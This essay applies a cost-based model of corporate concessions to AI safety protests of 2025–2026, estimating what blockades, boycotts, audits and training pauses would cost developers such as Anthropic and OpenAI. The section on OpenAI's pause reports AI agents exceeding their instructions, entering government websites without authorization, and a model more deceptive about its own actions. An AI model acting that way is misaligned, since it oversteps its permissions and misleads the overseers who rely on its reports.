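Token concessions cause the same problem. Northern Ireland's reform package partly met the demand on housing but left the demand on voting unmet. A researcher who recorded the package as one concession would classify the government as an accommodator and conclude that the model had failed, although the model had predicted wavering.

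Counting promises and compliance separately would help, because a company weighs the costs of each at a different time. Suppose a food company faces a boycott that would cost it $5 million. It can end the boycott at once with a promise that costs $100,000 to announce and will cost $3 million to carry out in five years, so it makes the promise. Five years later, the campaigners have moved on and the company expects to lose only $1 million by breaking its word, so it does. The rule predicts both decisions, but a study that stopped at the announcement would record the campaign as a success.

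Even a sincere promise may change little. Kellogg, who studied surgical residents, notes that organizations can adopt formal programs to satisfy outsiders while everyday work stays the same. In a possible example from McDonnell and colleagues, companies that introduced reports or committees became more willing to agree to shareholder proposals, but outside ratings of their social responsibility did not improve relative to those of similar companies.

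Public statements are a poor measure of concessions. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) collected 9,917 stances by 836 large companies in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* They found no rise in the number of stances after 899 advocacy-group campaigns against 357 of the companies. This is evidence that such campaigns do not routinely make companies speak out, but a company can change a policy without announcing it.

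The study also left out any campaign that came within six months of another against the same company. This made the effect of a single campaign easier to isolate, but it removed many of the companies under the most sustained pressure. By Luders's reasoning, these companies were the most likely to respond.

### Rival explanations

The main alternatives to the cost rule give more weight to publicity or to imitation. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) argued that boycotts threaten a company's sales and reputation mainly through media coverage, and that a company already in decline is easier to influence. He tested this on American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of coverage, particularly if their reputations had recently suffered.

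Firms could make concessions by imitating other firms, without facing much pressure themselves. Schneiberg (2013) describes research that treats the spread of practices between organizations as separate from movement pressure, though the spread may accompany or follow that pressure. For example, a few companies might give in to protesters, and others might then copy them because the new policy has come to seem normal.

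All three accounts predict many of the same concessions, so the most useful cases are those where they disagree.

| Situation | Cost rule | King's model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boycott does serious damage but gets no press | Concedes if granting the demand costs less | Less likely to concede | Depends on what similar firms do |
| Two firms face the same two costs, but one's reputation has recently fallen | Both respond alike | The weakened firm is more likely to concede | Both respond alike if their peers do |
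| Similar firms concede and lose money | Less likely to concede | Depends on publicity and the firm's own condition | May still follow them |
| Nobody presses the firm, conceding is expensive, and most similar firms have conceded | Holds out | Holds out | Concedes |

King's finding about reputation seems to support his model over the simple rule, in which a firm's earlier losses don't matter. But a company with a damaged reputation may have less loyal customers, so it could lose more sales from the same news coverage. A better test would compare companies that expected to lose the same amount.

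A campaign can attract publicity without influencing a company. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) examines about 2,500 campaigns against American companies. Advocacy groups were five to six times more likely to launch a campaign in the week of a company's annual meeting than at other times. Those campaigns attracted attention but had little immediate effect, because shareholders had already cast most of their votes. Earlier campaigns made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed and improved companies' environmental and social ratings.

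Campaigners choose their dates, and experienced groups tended to start earlier, so skill rather than timing might explain the difference. To check this, Fioretti and colleagues used an annual index of fashion companies, which is published on a date tied to the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh. Some companies happened to hold their annual meetings soon after publication and others much later. The results were similar. Timing can therefore matter as much as publicity, though campaigns at annual meetings may still help later ones by making an issue better known.

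These results fit the cost rule if an early campaign could make managers lose a vote and a late one could bring them little more than a day of bad press. But Fioretti and colleagues did not measure what managers expected to lose, so this interpretation could be another explanation fitted to the results afterwards.

Imitation is also hard to separate from cost. Desegregation spread to Southern cities that had seen no sit-ins, but merchants there could have been either copying others or learning from them that integration was safe. Luders's table already allows for imitation when both costs are low, since firms in that position are conformers, which follow local custom. The clearest evidence against the cost rule would be firms copying a concession they expected to be expensive, without any pressure.

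Companies tend to speak out at the same time. Conway and colleagues found that the number of stances companies took on an issue jumped in the month when news coverage of it peaked, and fell afterward. Companies may have been copying one another, or each may have noticed that its customers were paying attention. Their leaders' beliefs also played a part. When a new Democratic executive joined, a company took 0.34 more liberal stances that year, an increase equal to 47 percent of the average, but the effect did not clearly last into later years.

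## How much AI safety protest costs the developers

The AI safety movement's disruption cost can be estimated before anyone knows the outcome. Its activists fear that people will lose control of AI. Most of them want frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to pause or stop that work. By late 2026, street protest had cost these companies almost nothing. They faced much larger costs from other opponents, most of whom wanted something other than a pause or halt.

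### The protests of 2025 and 2026

PauseAI, founded in 2023, organizes lawful marches and lobbying. Stop AI's members block doors and accept arrest. Stop the AI Race organizes marches between the companies' offices. The table lists the main protests.

| Date | Target | Organizer | Main demand | Turnout | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 22, 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Close OpenAI and ban human-level AI | Unclear | Three arrests |
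| Sept. 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hunger strikers | Stop building superhuman AI | A handful | None apparent |
| Feb. 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, London | PauseAI and others | Pause development | About 300 | None apparent |
| March 21, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause if all leading developers do | Nearly 200 | None apparent |
| July 11, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | End the race | "Hundreds" | None apparent |
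| Sept. 17, 2026 | Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | End the race | About two dozen | None apparent |
| Oct. 20, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco, with rallies elsewhere | Irreplaceable | Freeze development while Congress writes rules | About two dozen at OpenAI | None apparent |
| Nov. 14, 2026 | Marches in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris | Stop the AI Race and others | An agreement between the US and China | Unclear | None apparent |
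| Nov. 19, 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI | Ban AI that builds its own successors | More than 100 | Entrance blocked for about 2.5 hours |

The big marches in March, in July and on November 14 could hardly have interrupted much work, because they took place on Saturdays, when few people would have been in the offices. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the March crowd at nearly 200. According to Futurism, an organizer, Michaël Trazzi, called that march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) has photographs of the larger July march. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced that the Paris march in November would go from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and addressed its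 demand to Presidents Trump and Xi, so the companies weren't the direct target.

Weekday rallies drew fewer people. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) counted about two dozen people in September. The "Freeze AI Now" rallies in October spanned 50 American cities and college campuses, organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and by civil rights and union leaders. But KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, and that they directed their main demand at Congress.

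Some activists had already concluded that brief rallies were too weak. Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying." Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days. Stop AI demonstrated repeatedly at OpenAI, and KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes members chaining doors shut. In February 2025, Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing.

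OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on November 21, 2025, because of a threat, not a protest. KQED reported that authorities believed the threat came from a Stop AI co-founder who had recently left the group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Such threats give a movement no leverage, because a company can't end them by granting the movement's demand.

Low turnout alone does not explain why AI safety protests cost developers little. About 300 students were protesting in Greensboro by the end of the first week, roughly as many people as marched in London in February 2026, but the students occupied seats that Woolworth's needed to sell lunch.

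### A blockade during the largest share sale on record

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). No company had raised more in an initial public offering. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

On the day of Anthropic's IPO, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. Some called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). Dozens of them blocked the doorway from about noon until police made arrests at about 2:30 p.m. (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). Pho saw at least four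 people in handcuffs, and the crowd had thinned considerably by then (*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

The blockade came too late to affect the sale. Anthropic had set the price before trading began, and the stock market closed at 1 p.m. San Francisco time, about an hour after the protesters reached the door. Investors had also already heard the protesters' warning from Anthropic itself, which had told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

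Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reports that police arrested at least four people who tried to block the Nasdaq building in Times Square to stop the IPO. Their group, Stop Funding Billionaires, feared that pension funds would lose money on AI shares, and some protesters objected to military uses of Anthropic's models. Pak (2026), in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*, reports that about a dozen members of climate and community groups had occupied Anthropic's New York lobby ten days earlier. Counting these protests as part of the AI safety movement would overstate its size.

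### What a blocked entrance costs

Suppose the San Francisco blockade made 1,000 employees lose two and a half hours each, and an hour of their work is worth $500 to Anthropic. The cost is

1,000 × 2.5 × $500 = $1.25 million

Both inputs are guesses, and the estimate is probably much too high. Many employees would have been inside by noon, and the rest could have worked on a laptop elsewhere. If the blockade wasted only a tenth as much time, it cost $125,000.

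Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $7.7 million an hour. Even the high estimate therefore equals only about ten minutes of revenue. If protesters repeated the blockade on all 250 working days in a year, the blockades would cost about $310 million, less than half a percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The police would presumably end such a campaign long before the year was over.

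The cost is so low because Anthropic's models run in data centers far from its office, and customers could keep using them while protesters sat in the doorway.

A protest would cost Anthropic far more if it delayed the whole company. Its revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that growth rate, running one day behind would reduce its revenue for a quarter by about 0.4 percent, or about $70 million. That is more than 50 times the high estimate of the blockade's cost, but blocking one entrance for a few hours is very unlikely to delay the whole company by a day.

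### Movement budgets and company budgets

PauseAI says it has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, with national groups in more than 15 countries. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about five minutes. In mid-2026, PauseAI had enough money to last until October and said it needed $300,000 a year just to keep its small executive team running. (PauseAI US is a separate organization.) Stop AI has relied on members willing to go to jail, some of whom were awaiting trial in late 2025.

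Anthropic had $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the third quarter. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

This contrast proves less than it seems to. The Greensboro students also had little money, and a target's wealth is not a factor in Luders's rule. A small budget matters mainly because it makes a campaign hard to sustain. A developer that expects the organizers to run out of money by the autumn can reasonably wait rather than concede.

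Protest groups' budgets could also grow quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2 billion in charges for a program that matches its employees' donations. If 1 percent of that sum reached protest groups, they would have more than 30 times all the money PauseAI has ever had. It is unclear how many AI company employees would want to fund protests against their employer.

### Whether the protesters are customers

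Lunch counters were vulnerable because the stores depended on the protesters' own community for sales and did business at a fixed place that protesters could occupy.

Activists would struggle to reduce Anthropic's revenue through a consumer boycott. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) notes that companies are its biggest customers. PitchBook (2026) put their share of revenue at 80 percent and counted more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. To cut Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent, activists would have to persuade 680 customers to leave, assuming each pays $1 million a year. Individual activists have little influence over companies' purchasing decisions, though a university or city government might adopt a purchasing ban, as many did against companies in South Africa.

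OpenAI sells more to individuals, which made a consumer boycott possible. The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 asked people to cancel ChatGPT, at first because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a large donation to a pro-Trump political group. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day.

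Organizers soon claimed 1.5 million participants, but this included people who had only signed up or shared the campaign's messages. Only OpenAI knows how many people canceled a paid subscription. If all 1.5 million had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million. If they had subscribed at the same rate as users overall, about 50 million out of 900 million at the time, it would have lost about $20 million. The actual loss was probably between these figures, because the campaign appealed especially to subscribers.

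OpenAI amended the contract within days to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI's own employees had also objected. OpenAI kept the contract, so the change probably cost it little.

In March, QuitGPT members joined the march for a pause, but the boycott was mainly about politics and military use. It also sent customers to a rival developer, Anthropic, whose Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. That suits a campaign to punish OpenAI, but it does much less for a movement that wants every developer to stop.

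### Data centers as a fixed place to protest

Data centers meet the second condition far better than offices do. A developer can't train or run its models without them, and each one needs land, power and usually permits from local officials. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed by the end of June. These figures are planned investment rather than losses, since a company that builds the same data center elsewhere loses only some time and preparation.

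Public opposition then grew. 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's reporting, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area and a Heatmap News poll in which 75 percent opposed one near their home. Opinion in the Heatmap poll had been evenly split a year earlier. At meetings before the share sale, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's chief financial officer about competition, pressure on profit margins and the effects of slower data-center construction. Gizmodo reported that the prospectus would present public opposition to AI and data centers as a key risk.

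Delay is expensive for a developer that is short of computing power. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than its long-term supply. Suppose a new data center would provide $1 billion worth of computing a year, and replacing that computing at short notice costs 50 percent more. If residents delay the data center by six months, the developer pays an extra $250 million, or 200 times the high estimate of the cost of the blocked entrance.

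Residents mostly object to higher power bills, noise and water use, though their cause overlaps a little with AI safety. Some signs at the October rally outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Not everyone in AI safety wants an alliance with the residents. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the movement would "be overwhelmed" by people who misunderstand the problem, and gave water use as an example of disagreement.

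Stalled data center construction may slow AI development whatever the opponents' reasons, which would please those who want a pause. It is much less useful for bargaining, because an AI safety group can't offer to end local residents' opposition in return for a concession. If Anthropic promised to ban recursive self-improvement, residents would still object to the data center near their homes, and Anthropic would face the same delay.

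### Lawsuits and government pressure

Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries have the same limitation. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Both cases concern the safety of existing products. A developer can respond by changing its product, but agreeing to pause its research would not end either case.

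The federal government can do more damage to an AI developer than any protest. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for the company's share sale. But officials may use that power against safety measures. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and Anthropic warned investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such losses are concession costs, because a developer risks them by doing what the safety movement wants.

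### Employees and shareholders

Employees are most likely to give the safety movement leverage. A developer depends on its researchers much as Woolworth's depended on shoppers, and some researchers share the movement's fears. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. He accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives" and joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19. He also said that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

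If replacing a researcher costs $2 million in recruiting, pay and lost time, one resignation costs more than the high estimate for the blockade. A hundred resignations would cost $200 million and might also slow the company's research. Employees have not resigned on that scale over a demand for a pause. The share sale could make employees more or less likely to resign, since it made many of them rich enough to leave but gave those with unsold shares a larger stake in the company's growth. Employees will also have less leverage if AI takes over more of the research.

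Shareholders have less power at Anthropic than they had at the companies in South Africa. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside investors can't pass a proposal that the founders oppose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. The trustees could press for a safety demand without any protest, but activists have no vote in choosing them and nothing obvious to withhold from them.

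## What AI safety demands would cost, and what could change the balance

The argument that AI safety campaigns will fail has three premises:

1. A firm gives in only when its disruption cost exceeds its concession cost.
2. Safety demands threaten a developer's main revenue and its place in the race, so its concession cost is very high.
3. Protest costs developers very little.

If all three are true, developers will not give in.

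Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for farm animals at The Humane League, made an early version of this argument in 2023. In his experience, a food company's decision was close to a simple financial calculation. Switching to cage-free eggs had a limited cost, so even a moderate campaign could cost the company more than switching would. He doubted that AI companies' decisions worked this way. Google handled more than 90 percent of web searches, yet it went into "code-red" mode when Microsoft's Bing released a chatbot. Johnston argued that if falling slightly behind is that dangerous, the cost of a safety concession may have no upper limit.

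The financial cost of meeting a safety demand can't exceed the value of the company's shares, which for Anthropic was about $1.75 trillion on the day it went public. No protest could threaten anything like that sum, so the pessimist's argument doesn't need the cost to be infinite. The bigger problem with the second premise is that it treats all safety demands as equally expensive.

### Four demands, from cheap to dear

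Anthropic publishes its accounts, so it is the easiest developer to make estimates for. At its third-quarter rate, it takes in about $68 billion a year.

Publishing a safety policy costs little more than staff time. Ten employees working on it for a year, at the $500 an hour assumed for the blockade, would cost about $10 million, or less than an hour and a half of revenue. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and by the end of 2025 every leading American developer had one.

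Outside audits cost more. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices, badges and company laptops. He made the promise unilaterally, so he presumably thought Anthropic could bear the cost even if no other company did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would too.

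The fees may not be the main expense, because an auditor might find a problem that holds up a model. Let A be the yearly cost of the audits, q the chance that they cause a delay the company would otherwise have avoided, and R the cost of that delay. The concession cost is then

C = A + qR

Running one day behind would cost Anthropic about $70 million of revenue in a quarter, and running a month behind would cost about $2 billion. If R is the $2 billion from a month's delay, A is $100 million and q is 5 percent, audits cost $200 million a year.

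A delayed release should usually cost less than $2 billion a month, because the company can keep selling its older models. In June 2026, the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, though it might have grown faster without the interruption.

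Stopping training for good would cost far more. Investors value Anthropic at about 26 times its annual revenue because they expect it to keep growing with better models. If its existing models alone were worth five times annual revenue, or $340 billion, stopping would cost shareholders about $1.4 trillion.

A cost counts as high in the table if it exceeds 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, or $680 million. The cost of protest is below that threshold in every row, because even a blockade on every working day would cost the company at most about $310 million a year.

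| Demand | Rough concession cost | Type if protest is the only pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | $10 million | Conformer |
| Accept outside audits | $200 million a year | Conformer |
| Delay everything by a month | $2 billion a quarter | Resister |
| Stop training for good | $1.4 trillion | Resister |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, and some count lost revenue rather than lost profit. But the gap between the second and fourth rows is so large that better figures would probably not change the ranking. The pessimistic argument is therefore convincing about a permanent stop and fairly convincing about a long delay. It fails for policies and audits, which a developer may accept simply because its rivals have.

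### Why OpenAI paused

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it had additional safeguards. The table suggests that OpenAI should have resisted doing this. A week later, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Protest is a poor explanation, because the small rally outside Dreamforce that month had not noticeably hurt OpenAI. The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew much more attention, but OpenAI had probably started discussing a slowdown before he resigned. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, places his resignation a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, and Altman wrote that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman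 back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

The models' behavior explains more. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents sometimes exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra as better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks unaided, but also more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Customers might not have trusted such a model for long. Holding it back spared OpenAI the damage from its faults, and this avoided damage must be subtracted from the concession cost. If it was large enough, the concession cost was negative and OpenAI would have held the model back without outside pressure.

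OpenAI could also end the pause whenever it judged its safeguards adequate, so the pause cost much less than the open-ended halt that most protesters want. It may still have been costly, since OpenAI also put off going public for the year while it continued its safety work.

A dangerous model can therefore make an expensive demand affordable without any effort by campaigners. This may not last, because the concession cost rises again once the company thinks it has fixed the problem.

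### When racing helps the campaigners

Another researcher replied to Johnston that the race could help campaigners, because if falling behind is so costly, a campaign that slows a company by even a few months is a powerful threat. Johnston accepted the point and became much less certain that no campaign could ever cost a company enough to make it give in.

The reply is right that racing raises both costs, but this doesn't always help campaigners. Let v be the value of one day's progress to the developer, d the number of days that holding out would cost it, and c the number of days that conceding would cost it. As before, A is what it spends on the concession. It should concede when

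v × (d − c) > A

A faster race makes the developer more willing to concede if the campaign would delay it more than conceding would, and less willing if conceding would delay it more.

Suppose campaigners want audits that would cost a developer $100 million and delay it by one day, while their campaign would delay it by three days. If a day is worth $70 million, conceding saves two days, worth $140 million, so the developer should agree. If a day is worth only $35 million, it should refuse. If the campaigners instead asked for a 30-day pause, conceding would delay the developer 27 days longer than holding out, so it should refuse however much a day is worth.

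The reply therefore helps most with demands that a developer can easily meet, and only if campaigners can delay the developer rather than just cost it money. Blocking a doorway hardly delays it. Important researchers might delay it by resigning or threatening to resign, but they would have to be willing to return or stay if it conceded.

A campaign that slows one AI developer threatens it more than a campaign that slows all developers equally, because the targeted company falls behind its rivals. But this gives those rivals an advantage, and the company most likely to respond may also be the one that already takes safety most seriously. Campaigners therefore have a good reason to hesitate before singling out one company.

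### The comparison with genetically modified crops

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, compared them in 2023 with the European campaign against GM crops. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. In a related study, he guessed that protest had raised the chance of Europe's moratorium on new GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. His guess fits the evidence that supermarkets and governments responded to the campaign.

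Harrison saw some reasons for optimism about AI safety campaigns. The public was already worried about AI, and even small protests against GM crops had received a lot of press coverage. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of political allies. Opponents of GM crops had the support of Green parties in several European governments, while it was unclear whether any policymaker supported an AI pause. He also stressed the role of luck, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had turned Europeans against GM food at a convenient time for campaigners.

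He doubted that pressure on developers would stop AI development, partly because they were not seeking short-term profit. OpenAI, for example, lost $540 million in 2022. But he thought pressure could win narrower changes. In 2018, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone video, after about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the project.

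Developers now have large revenues to protect, and the misbehavior of AI agents in 2026 may be the kind of event Harrison thought campaigners needed. But political support is still weak at the top of the American government. President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

The European campaign was strongest where supermarkets could drop GM ingredients cheaply, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. A business that relies on AI can change developers, but it can't easily do without AI. It might insist on buying from a developer that accepts audits, since this would cost it almost nothing. It has much less reason to demand a pause that would deprive it of better models.

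### Pledges that depend on rivals

Campaigners can also try to make concessions cheaper. The marchers of March 2026 asked each company to promise to pause if all the other leading developers did too. Such a promise costs nothing until the others agree. If Anthropic thought a joint pause would cost it $500 million and put the chance of everyone agreeing at 1 percent, the expected cost would be $5 million.

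The same low probability also makes the promise worth little at first. It is useful mainly for changing what rivals expect. In the Birmingham example, a store owner should integrate once he thinks his rival is more likely than not to do the same, and a public promise from that rival can help convince him. For AI developers, the promise would also have to specify which rivals must stop and how anyone would check that they had.

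Conditions can also weaken a commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training a model if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, and replaced it with a narrower promise to delay development if it was both ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. That may be true, but no developer will stop if they all reason this way.

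Meanwhile, developers have made other commitments. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test early versions of their models, as giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report | Weakened |
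| April 2025 | OpenAI | Made some safeguards depend on rivals | Weakened |
| August 2025 | xAI | Published a safety policy three months after its own deadline | Gained |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training without adequate safeguards | Weakened |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI | Agreed to government testing before release | Gained |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised access for outside evaluators | Gained |
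| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused its most advanced training and held back a model | Gained, for a period it chose |
| December 2026 | Six companies | Agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year | Gained |

Most of this fits the ranking by cost. Developers dropped or loosened promises that could have forced them to stop, and accepted more testing and auditing. OpenAI's pause is the exception, but it covered particular models and was not a lasting promise. Google's late safety report shows that companies can neglect even cheap commitments when a release is urgent.

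### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies promised "robust internal controls," an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

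The Accord was partly the companies' own work. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft before a White House lunch and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. It was one page long and had no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding." The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

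The dates came on December 3. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

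This is a collective settlement in several respects. A small number of rivals made the same promises with the same deadlines, and outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, so no company has to worry about being the only one that does.

It is harder to know what the auditors will do. They have no set date to finish, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a very limited review. The controls have a more specific stated purpose, and the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways."

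In 2023 Johnston had warned about vague promises, noting that food companies readily said they were committed to animal welfare but were much more reluctant to promise to meet a particular certified standard. He wanted a trusted independent body to approve safety tests, so that a developer could commit to running them on all its new frontier models and publishing the results, even before anyone had settled the details. The voluntary pledges that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023 were also vague. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology. The dates agreed in December 2026 are an improvement, but the signatories still have no common standard to meet.

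The companies may also have hoped to avoid something stricter. A developer can accept audits to reduce the pressure for a slowdown, like the department store owner who desegregates his snack bar but keeps the tearoom white. No published evidence proves that this was the motive. The Accord contains only demands that rank among the least costly, so it doesn't show whether rivals could agree on a costly one.

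### Rivals outside the Accord

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Both had made the 2023 pledges, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), and Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May. Not signing therefore doesn't mean they reject all oversight.

It also does the signatories little harm. In the Birmingham example, a store that trusted its rival would join a settlement when H − G > S, where H is what protest costs a lone holdout, G is the business the holdout takes from the others, and S is what each store loses if all concede. With audits, G is close to zero, because few customers will leave a developer for having an auditor.

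In a slowdown, by contrast, a company that kept training while its rivals stopped could soon offer a better model and take many of their customers, so G would be large. If the holdout faced no penalty and little protest, H would be almost zero. The inequality would then fail, and each company would do better by continuing even if it believed the others would stop.

Chinese developers make this harder because American protesters can do little to increase H for them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but the commitments didn't require them to slow down along with American companies. Trump says there is no second place in the contest with China, although the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for handling AI incidents.

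Foreign competition limits how long a slowdown could last but does not rule one out. American developers would keep some lead if a joint slowdown delayed them by fewer months than they are ahead. Amodei used similar reasoning when he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage." Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot," which implies some room to slow down, though he drew the opposite conclusion. As the lead shrank, some customers might still switch to cheaper Chinese models before China had caught up.

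Amodei thought an agreement with China would be most feasible on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, harder on testing models before release, and harder still on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Concession costs rise in roughly the same order. A ban on helping people build biological weapons would cost a developer almost no revenue, while a speed limit would affect its position relative to competitors.

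### What a law would change

A law can raise the cost of refusing and lower the cost of conceding, as Title II did for restaurants, because it also binds competitors. An AI safety law could bring in Microsoft and Amazon and give H a real value. It might also protect developers from antitrust law, since an agreement among rivals to slow down could look like a cartel. Altman said that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is clearly true of audits, but a joint limit on training would carry more legal risk.

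Even a modest penalty may be enough to make companies meet a demand that costs them little. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine that size would not affect a company's decision about whether to stop training. The government removed Anthropic's models from the market in June 2026. The threat of removal is much stronger than such a fine, and would probably be enough to enforce a delay.

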